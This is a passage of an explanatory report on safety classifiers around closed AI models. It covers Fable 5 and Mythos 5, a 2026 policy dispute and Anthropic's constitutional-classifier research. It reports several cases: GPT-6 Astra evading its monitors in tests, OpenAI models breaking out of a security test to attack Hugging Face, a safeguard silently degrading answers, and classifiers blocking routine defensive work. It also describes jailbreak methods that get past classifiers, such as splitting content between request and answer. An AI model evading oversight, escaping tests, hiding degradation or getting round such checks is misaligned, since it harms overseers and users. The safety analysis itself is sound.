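# Safety classifiers and guardrails around closed AI models: what providers can control and what they cannot

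## How a closed model is served and where safeguards sit

A closed AI model is one whose weights stay with the company that runs it. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The company, or provider, keeps them on servers it owns or rents. Customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests and get answers back. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work this way. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

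Every request to a closed model passes through machines the provider controls, so the provider can read it, block it, send it to a different model or keep a copy. Providers use this control to run safeguards, or guardrails, which are meant to stop people from using a model for harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They train some safeguards into the model and run others as separate software around it, chiefly safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that score a request or an answer for harmfulness and can trigger a block.

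Text-moderation filters were the forerunners of these classifiers. In August 2022, OpenAI gave developers a free filter that scored text for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Meta released Llama Guard, a downloadable model that labels both prompts and answers, in December 2023, and OpenAI extended its filter to images in September 2024. Developers could mostly decide whether to use such a filter and what to do with the result.

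Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that customers cannot switch off. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch only vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software, could use it.

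### The path of a request

When a programmer asks Fable 5 why a program keeps crashing, the request arrives under an account, so the provider knows which customer sent it and can compare it with that customer's earlier traffic. The provider can close the account, cap its usage, or apply stricter or looser rules to it. It usually loosens rules only after checking who the user is and what the work is for. Stricter rules can also be built into the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

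However, a provider learns only a limited amount about a user from an account. When a US export-control order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The input check comes next. On every request to Fable 5, classifiers examine everything the model is about to read: the user's message, stored memory, web search results, attached files and material from connected services. A block can therefore come from text the user never typed, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If the programmer's file contains a sample of malicious code, the classifiers may flag an innocent question about a crash. The provider can see the message and the file at this point but not the user's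 purpose, because a defender and an attacker can send the same words.

When the input check fires, the main model produces nothing. The API returns an ordinary, successful response marked as a refusal, usually with a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing frontier models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a catch-all for other breaches of the usage policy. Customers who use the model through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for renting AI models, get the same kind of refusal, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. AWS warns them to expect materially more refusals than on earlier Claude models.

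If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which can still decline it because of refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks. The provider can also see the model's raw reasoning, which the customer cannot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 always writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers and that Anthropic never returns the raw text, though developers can ask for a summary or leave the reasoning out.

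The checks continue while the model generates its answer. Most chat products stream the answer, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes how classifiers can stop the stream partway. By then, some text may already be on the user's screen. Anthropic tells developers to treat this text as incomplete and discard it, but cannot take it back. Without streaming, the provider holds the answer until it is finished and can withhold all of it.

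After sending an answer, the provider cannot see what the programmer does with it unless a later request reveals it, but the provider does have a log. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, then deletes it, and says it does not train on it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, the purpose is to detect new kinds of attack and reduce wrongful blocks. Paying users of earlier Claude models could opt out of storage, an option that firms in regulated industries often need. Anthropic has since loosened the rule. On its product page for the current version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, 30 days is still the default, but eligible customers can have no retention until Anthropic finishes a system that runs the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, Anthropic presumably has little data from those customers to review later.

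Reviewing stored traffic is the slowest safeguard. Staff and automated systems look for patterns of misuse that no single exchange reveals, and the provider can then close accounts or retrain its classifiers. To catch harm that starts with the model rather than the user, OpenAI also monitors all traffic in which Astra uses tools, such as a browser or command line, for signs that the model is overstepping its instructions. OpenAI concedes that it can now see such behavior less clearly. In tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

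### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an unusually clear example of the difference between refusal training and an external classifier. Refusal training changes a model's weights, and these two products have the same weights, so whatever separates them must be in the software around the model.

Anthropic describes the difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 somewhat differently in different places. According to its developer documentation, Mythos 5 does not include the classifiers that can decline requests on Fable 5. The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the safeguards as lifted "in some areas". Mythos 5 probably runs without the new classifiers but keeps other protections, including refusal training.

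Test scores show roughly how much the outer layer changes. On ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, iTnews reported 10.75 points for Mythos 5 and 5.56 for Claude Opus 4.8, the older and weaker model to which Fable 5 passed its blocked requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers recognise the subject and Opus 4.8 answers instead. An ordinary user of Fable 5 gets roughly half the ExploitBench performance that the weights can deliver. Someone who got past the classifiers would have access to the Mythos model's full capability, subject to whatever refusal training it has, so the robustness of the outer layer matters much more for Fable 5 than it would for a weaker model.

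External classifiers are also easier to change than refusal training. To alter refusal training, a provider has to retrain the main model, which may disturb its other behaviour. It can replace a classifier without retraining the main model, and can switch the classifier on for some customers and off for others. OpenAI's adjustable refusals fall in between, because the company trained the range of behaviour into Astra and picks the setting for each user afterwards.

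### What happens to a blocked request

Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), and the development of frontier AI models. It also has the older classifiers against chemical and biological weapons that run on all of Anthropic's recent frontier models. The new classifiers cover biology broadly. As late as October 2026, Anthropic was advising against using Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research and drug development, because the safeguards caught a large fraction of questions on virology, toxicology, and drug and molecular design. The classifier for frontier AI work is much narrower and covers tasks such as building the infrastructure for very large training runs.

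When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system can send the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This is called fallback, and at launch the fallback model was always Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Fallback still gives some help to harmless users who set off a classifier by mistake, while limiting malicious users to what Opus 4.8 can offer. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which may block the request again.

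iTnews reported at launch that when Fable 5 detected an attempt to build a competing frontier model, one of its safeguards made its answers less useful, with no fallback and no notice to the user. Anthropic replaced this safeguard within two days with an ordinary, visible fallback, according to the system card's changelog. A provider can degrade an answer as easily as block it, and the customer may have no way to tell.

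In Anthropic's apps, fallback is on by default. After a switch, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user changes back, which may trigger the same block again because the message that caused it is still in the conversation. Developers who use the API have to turn fallback on. They can accept the model Anthropic recommends for each category or choose up to three themselves, and for about an hour after a fallback, the system sends later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute. Some blocks have no recommended substitute. For example, a request to reproduce the model's private reasoning fails. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for blocks that came before any output. It now charges for blocks in biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction, where it measures few mistakes, so that large-scale probing of the safeguards costs money.

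As of late November 2026, the current version is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same design as before, one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, but there are now two fallback models. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says it sets safeguards for each model and category according to what the model can do, which would explain why an older model still handles the cybersecurity requests.

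### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. Any threshold will lead to some mistakes, which are either false positives (harmless exchanges that the system blocks) or false negatives (harmful exchanges that it lets through).

In an invented example, a classifier gives each of 10,000 requests about computer security a score between 0 and 1, and 100 of those requests are harmful.

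| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through (false negatives) | Harmless requests blocked (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 1,500 |

Every row uses the same classifier. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 250 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only eight more harmful requests and blocks another 1,200 harmless ones, or 150 for each additional harmful request stopped. This ratio is even worse when misuse is rare. If only ten of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the lowest threshold would still block about 1,500 harmless ones to catch nine or ten.

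Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A provider can create such a margin by lowering the classifier's blocking threshold or by training the classifier to treat borderline tasks as ones to block. Either way, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic said that users would find the result frustrating.

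What counts as an error also depends on whose rule one applies. People who defend software routinely search code for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic classes this work as ambiguous and deliberately has Fable 5's classifiers block it. Such a block is correct under Anthropic's rule, though the defender would call it a false positive.

This is one reason to read published block rates with care. Anthropic's launch figure, that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests. The rates have fallen since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported an 85% drop for medical and biology questions with the September release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)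 reported that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 in early testing. A drop in blocks does not by itself show that the classifiers improved, because a provider could get a similar drop by raising the threshold, which would let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is the only way to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

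### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, whoever runs the model makes all of these choices. The developer can train it to refuse requests before release, and that training is part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken it with further training. The developer can also publish a classifier alongside the model, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but the operator decides whether to run it, what threshold to set, and whether to keep logs. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers may well build a serving path much like Anthropic's, but a customer who dislikes its safeguards can take the same weights to another host or run them at home. The developer also can't tighten safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded.

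Fable 5's design depends on the model staying closed. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, and its classifiers make it a different product. If Anthropic published the weights, it would be releasing Mythos 5, and anyone running the model could leave the classifiers out.

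## Four views of what provider safeguards can achieve

Most of the public argument about safeguards on closed models dates from June 2026 and concerns Fable 5. Within days of its release, researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic, government officials and many security professionals publicly explained their positions. Their arguments fall into four views, and most people hold more than one.

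### Withhold the dangerous part and release the rest

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that safeguards let them sell a model widely while withholding the capability that makes it dangerous. The alternative is to withhold the whole model, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos model in April 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying hacking abilities as that model, and according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, this history explains why its classifiers are so strict. People whose work has nothing to do with hacking or biology still get nearly everything the model can do, and Anthropic accepted that other users would be frustrated so that it could release the model widely.

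The argument holds even if safeguards are imperfect. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should block, so it layers refusal training, classifiers and later review of traffic. If each of three layers missed one harmful request in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one harmful request in a thousand would get past all three. Real layers probably share some weaknesses, since a request that gets past the main model's refusal training may also get past a classifier, so the true figure would lie between one in a thousand and one in ten. Either way, an attacker has to spend time and money looking for a request that works, and the failed attempts leave a record.

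Anthropic also argues that a jailbreak can succeed without yielding anything dangerous. A minor jailbreak gets the user only into the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, and Anthropic worries about this kind most. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding minor because the model did routine defensive work that the classifiers block only as a precaution. Anthropic hopes it and its partners will find any major jailbreak before attackers do, and in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem.

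OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a more capable model. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's internal risk framework. Given the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, but to limit its use for advanced security work to a small group of testers at first and later to defenders in its Daybreak Blue programme. It expected the safeguards to hinder defenders more than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

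Both companies have a commercial interest in this view, since they earn little from a model they withhold. The view may still be right, but their interest in it is a reason to want independent evidence.

### Blocking hurts defenders more than attackers

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, often in the same way. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, made this point in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He thought Fable 5 had alarmed the White House because it could write proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a vulnerability is real. An attacker can use a proof of concept as a blueprint for breaking in, but it also helps a security team understand what it has to protect. A classifier that blocks proofs of concept therefore takes them away from attackers and defenders alike.

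Critics of broad blocking believe it hurts defenders more than attackers, because attackers have more ways around it. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, said in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." For example, a security engineer at a bank uses the tools the bank has approved. If the model declines a request, the engineer gets a weaker answer or none. An attacker can keep trying, open another account or switch to a model without such classifiers.

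In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris, who runs the company, makes the fullest case that safeguards hinder defenders. She argues that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, so a classifier that flags more of this work slows defenders directly, while the flaws stay in the software whether or not a model points them out. She does not think verified access (looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked) solves the problem, because most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, including many of those that most need help.

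Moussouris argues partly from experience. She served on the US delegation to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, and renegotiated its controls on intrusion software. As first written, those controls would have required export licences for the urgent information sharing that incident response depends on. She also points to the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Browsers and web services therefore shipped with weak encryption, which attackers exploited. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor and former White House adviser, drew the same parallel in an interview for *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He added that the United States harms its own security if banks and power companies in allied countries cannot get the best defensive tools.

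The parallel with encryption is limited, because encryption mostly protects whoever uses it, whereas an attacker can aim a model that finds and exploits flaws directly at a target. A better example for this view comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier recounts in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security) that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to analyse the attack, because both companies restrict security work. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

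Much of the criticism in June was about the government's order rather than the classifiers. More than 80 executives and experts, led by Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift its restrictions. They sided with Anthropic on that point but called the classifiers "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". Moussouris made the same argument against the classifiers in July, after Anthropic had restored Fable 5 with a stricter one. She would keep some of them but wants to remove those most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs.

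### Attackers can use another model

A safeguard can prevent only the harm that an attacker could not have done without the model. If the attacker can get the same help from another model, even a robust block achieves very little against them. The open letter's signatories made this argument about Amazon's finding, saying that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do the same work. Anthropic's tests later supported this claim. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quoted their broader claim that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

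Schneier goes much further and calls all attempts at control futile, including restricted access, classifiers, export controls and pauses in research. He gives two main reasons. First, he argues that a smaller model can match a frontier model if it has a better harness, the software that determines what a model sees and can do. He cites the Czech company Aisle, which reproduced Mythos's vulnerability findings with a smaller and cheaper model. Second, the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3, which Schneier considers a rival to the leading American models. Anyone can download it and use it for an attack. National rules do not bind foreign developers, and rules for cloud services do not cover a model running on someone's own computer. He puts any American lead at a few months and concludes that governments should focus on getting the best models to defenders.

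"Futile" seems too strong for Schneier's evidence. Reproducing a finding may be easier than discovering a flaw when nobody knows where it is. Stamos, who agrees with Schneier about much of this, told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attack chains. If he was right, Fable 5's classifiers were blocking a capability in June that attackers could not easily get elsewhere. A lead of a few months also has some value if defenders use the time to fix their software. Schneier's argument is strongest for tasks that many models can already do, and it applies to more tasks as other developers catch up.

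### Some failures are too serious to leave to the provider

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, gave the most detailed public defence of the government's order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that the safeguards separated a consumer product from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He said that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards, and that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety when it declined to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

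Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a more specific reason in his letter to Anthropic. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which described a copy of the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. This points to the argument that a government may know things about its adversaries that a provider does not. That argument does not depend on anyone's good faith. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

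The two sides also disagree about what happened. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an unnamed White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The government's case is hard to assess because, as Rep. Liccardo's office noted the following week, the government had given no official explanation. The reasons above come from a social media post, a letter seen by journalists, and officials, most of them unnamed.

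Whoever was right in June, a provider has a reason to judge faults in its own model leniently, because it bears the losses from withdrawing the model while other people bear most of the harm from an attack. The provider also sets the scale for judging those faults. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticizes developers for grading jailbreaks on opaque, inconsistent scales, so that one company's most severe category might barely concern another. Rishi Sunak, who created the UK's AI Security Institute as prime minister, told The Star, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The US senator Mark Warner accepts that export restrictions may sometimes be right, but he told CyberScoop that they need a transparent process with consistent standards, which he did not think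 the administration had followed. He wants Congress to write such a process into law.

Official testers have taken a narrower position. The AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around safeguards, as software companies do for bugs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports their warnings that sorting through submissions may take considerable effort and that a company needs sound security practices first. Such programmes would give providers better information while leaving the decision to them. According to Anthropic, the main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 were extraordinarily strong. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that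 CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decision to impose the controls. The argument for letting governments decide is more persuasive when their own experts are involved.

### Which views fit together

Moussouris and the providers agree more than her tone suggests. She would keep some classifiers, OpenAI wants defenders to face less friction than they did at Astra's launch, and Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives. They disagree about what to block and how many people to exempt.

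Anthropic also accepts that governments should have a role. It has promised government testers early access to its models and safeguards. It wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, a position close to Warner's. It disagreed that a narrow jailbreak was reason enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users.

Stamos and Schneier both argue that classifiers obstruct defenders and that attackers can use other models instead. The second argument strengthens the first, because if attackers have a good substitute, a block hinders almost only defenders. But even if no other model could do what Mythos does, classifiers would still obstruct defenders, and the question would be whether the protection justified that.

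Schneier's claim that control is futile contradicts both the providers' view and the government's. If any attacker can download an equally capable model, Anthropic can't keep that capability from attackers, and forcing it to repair a classifier protects nobody. The more modest claim that safeguards delay attackers for a limited time is compatible with the other views.

Anthropic and the signatories of the open letter agree that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers obtained. Anthropic concludes that the safeguards still protected the capabilities that matter, while many of the signatories conclude that the classifiers were blocking ordinary work that anyone could do elsewhere, and the same classifier can do both.

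### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to five questions, and evidence can settle a good deal of the first four.

1. How hard are the safeguards to defeat? Anthropic's position can survive many minor jailbreaks. It could not survive a cheap universal one, which would give any customer the full abilities of Mythos.
2. Can the provider repair faults in time? Anthropic expects some jailbreaks and relies on fixing the serious ones before attackers use them. The government's complaint was that Anthropic would not act quickly enough on a fault it already knew about.
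3. How much legitimate work do the safeguards block? If the answer is a little, defenders lose some convenience. If it is a lot, and verified access reaches few of them, Moussouris may be right that the safeguards weaken security overall.
4. What do other models already offer? The answer differs between finding a simple bug and running an autonomous attack, and between security and biology. It also changes from month to month.
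5. Who should decide what to block and how serious a failure is? Providers know their systems best but profit from keeping them available. Governments answer to the public, though in June 2026 the US government acted without explaining itself to the public. Better test results would help either of them to decide well, but would not determine which of them should have the final say.

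## How safety classifiers are built and run

The way a provider builds a safeguard affects how hard it is to defeat, how often it blocks harmless work and how much it costs to run. Anthropic described its method in a January 2025 paper and a much cheaper version in another paper a year later. Both papers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and almost all the results are Anthropic's own measurements. Neither paper tests cybersecurity classifiers, which caused most of the argument over Fable 5. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built related systems, and Google's tests do cover cybersecurity.

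### Rules and training examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a constitution, a set of written rules about what the classifier should allow and block. Their rules for chemical weapons block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and with scaling up production. They allow lists of common medicines, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a simpler example in which the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list of allowed content is meant to keep the classifier from treating all chemistry as dangerous, and Sharma and colleagues consider it essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

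The classifier then needs a large number of labelled examples, and a language model writes most of them. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which it has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model writes requests for every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any example in which the helpful-only model refused by accident.

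Next, the developers use software to create more examples from the existing ones. The software translates them into other languages, paraphrases them, changes the instructions around them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. A language model also generates new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones. To show the classifier what ordinary requests look like, Anthropic adds harmless requests that it collected from contractors rather than from its customers' conversations.

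The main advantage of this approach is speed. When developers learn of a new kind of harm, they can edit the constitution and generate a new training set without collecting examples by hand. But the generated requests may differ from what people type. Anthropic's researchers suggested in 2026 that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

### Training, thresholds and blocking

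The 2025 system has two classifiers. Each is an existing language model that Anthropic fine-tuned, or trained further, on one narrow task. The input classifier checks only the request, and the output classifier checks only the answer, as the main model generates it.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training is awkward because each training example has one label for the whole answer, but the classifier makes hundreds of estimates. At the start of training, Sharma and colleagues compare every estimate with the label. Over the first three-quarters of training, they gradually switch to comparing the highest estimate so far with the label.

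In use, the highest estimate matters because one score above the threshold permanently stops the answer. But training on that estimate from the start can be unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the token with the highest score.

The developers choose the thresholds last. For the improved 2025 version, they tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding three limits on false positives:

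- 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations;
- 5% on single requests from WildChat;
- 5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much.

Sharma and colleagues decided how many wrongful blocks they could accept, then got as much protection as the classifiers could give within those limits. They found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting all generally helped.

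The software that acts on a classifier's scores has to work too. During Anthropic's tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a bug was responsible. It let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic tested two versions of its safety classifiers in 2025, and people often confuse their results. Human attackers tested a very strict prototype. Anthropic tested a later version only with automated attacks, and the widely quoted figures, a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals and 23.7% more compute, come from that version.

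For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security faults, and about 183 of them actively took part. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons, preferably with a single jailbreak, and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a range of 3,200 to 7,400, so they usually write "over 3,000 hours".

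A language model marked the answers by comparing them with an unrestricted model's. For each question, it listed the details the unrestricted model usually gave, then counted how many appeared in the participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unrestricted model's. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no participant passed on more than six questions, even with all of their reports combined.

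The grading probably overstated the attackers' success. Many of the top reports scored well by exploiting the grader, for instance with long answers that contained little useful help. However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test showed that classifiers could resist a determined group of attackers, but only with a refusal rate too high for a commercial product.

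The later version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for its classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In Anthropic's automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

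The rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The rise also depends on how much the constitution covers. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to their CBRN rules instead of chemical weapons alone, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%.

The researchers also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the human test. Against a model with no safety training, these prompts succeeded about 16% of the time. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%, while an input classifier lowered it to 2% and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The rate was low even for the unprotected model, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer met the grader's criteria.

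In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers withstood the attacks for five days. By the end, four of the 339 participants had got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Anthropic made the task easier by providing an automatic grader that told people when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have had to find out in a laboratory. It also made the task easier by leaving the classifiers unchanged all week instead of repairing them as attacks came in.

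A partial failure of the safeguards may still leave an attacker without a weapon, because making one takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got detailed answers to six questions in ten. If a process had ten steps and each needed a detailed answer, an attacker with a 60% chance at each step would get all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. This overstates the protection, because an attacker who fails at one step can try again or look elsewhere, and a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

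### Judging the answer together with the request

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by attacking Anthropic's own earlier design, which was weak because its output classifier checked the answer without the request. Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the request, and some requests look harmless until the model begins to answer. An attacker could therefore split harmful content between the two so that neither the input classifier nor the output classifier received enough of it to flag.

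To fix this, Anthropic's researchers used an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the request that led to it. It first scores the request alone. Then, as the main model writes, it scores the answer in batches of tokens, taking the request into account. The existing input classifier worked well when the researchers ran it on the whole exchange, so they did not need to train a new kind of classifier, and they dropped the separate output classifier.

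They then compared the two designs in another paid red-teaming programme, this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the old design answered all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours to find.

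Attacks like these can also make the model less useful. The researchers tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model normally answered 74% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive worse help than the model could give. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find another attack that lowers accuracy less.

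The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now processed the answers as well as the requests. Most of the rest of the 2026 work went into reducing that compute.

### Checking everything cheaply first

Most requests have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the compute-intensive classifier, which determines whether to block them. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one uses only some extra computing time and the user never notices.

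In Anthropic's cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the costly one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the costly classifier on one exchange costs one unit, the average cost per exchange is:

$$0.33 + (0.10 \times 1) = 0.43 \text{ units}$$

The provider cuts its cost by more than half, to 0.43 units. The cheap classifier accounts for 0.33 of those units, or 77%, because it runs on all traffic. Running the costly classifier on only 5% of traffic would therefore lower the total only slightly, to 0.38 units, while halving the cost of the cheap classifier would lower it to about 0.27.

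The whole cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, but much of this reduction came from Anthropic's move to newer models and more efficient software. Those changes alone cut the exchange classifier's computing by a factor of three. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the simple estimate.

A cascade can also miss more harmful exchanges, because the second, more compute-intensive classifier checks only what the first one flags. If the first classifier flagged 98% of harmful exchanges and the second caught 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier red-teaming.

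Participants in the paid programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the cascade, about the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of their jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unrestricted model gives. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A paid programme can therefore miss universal jailbreaks that exist.

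### Reading the model's activations

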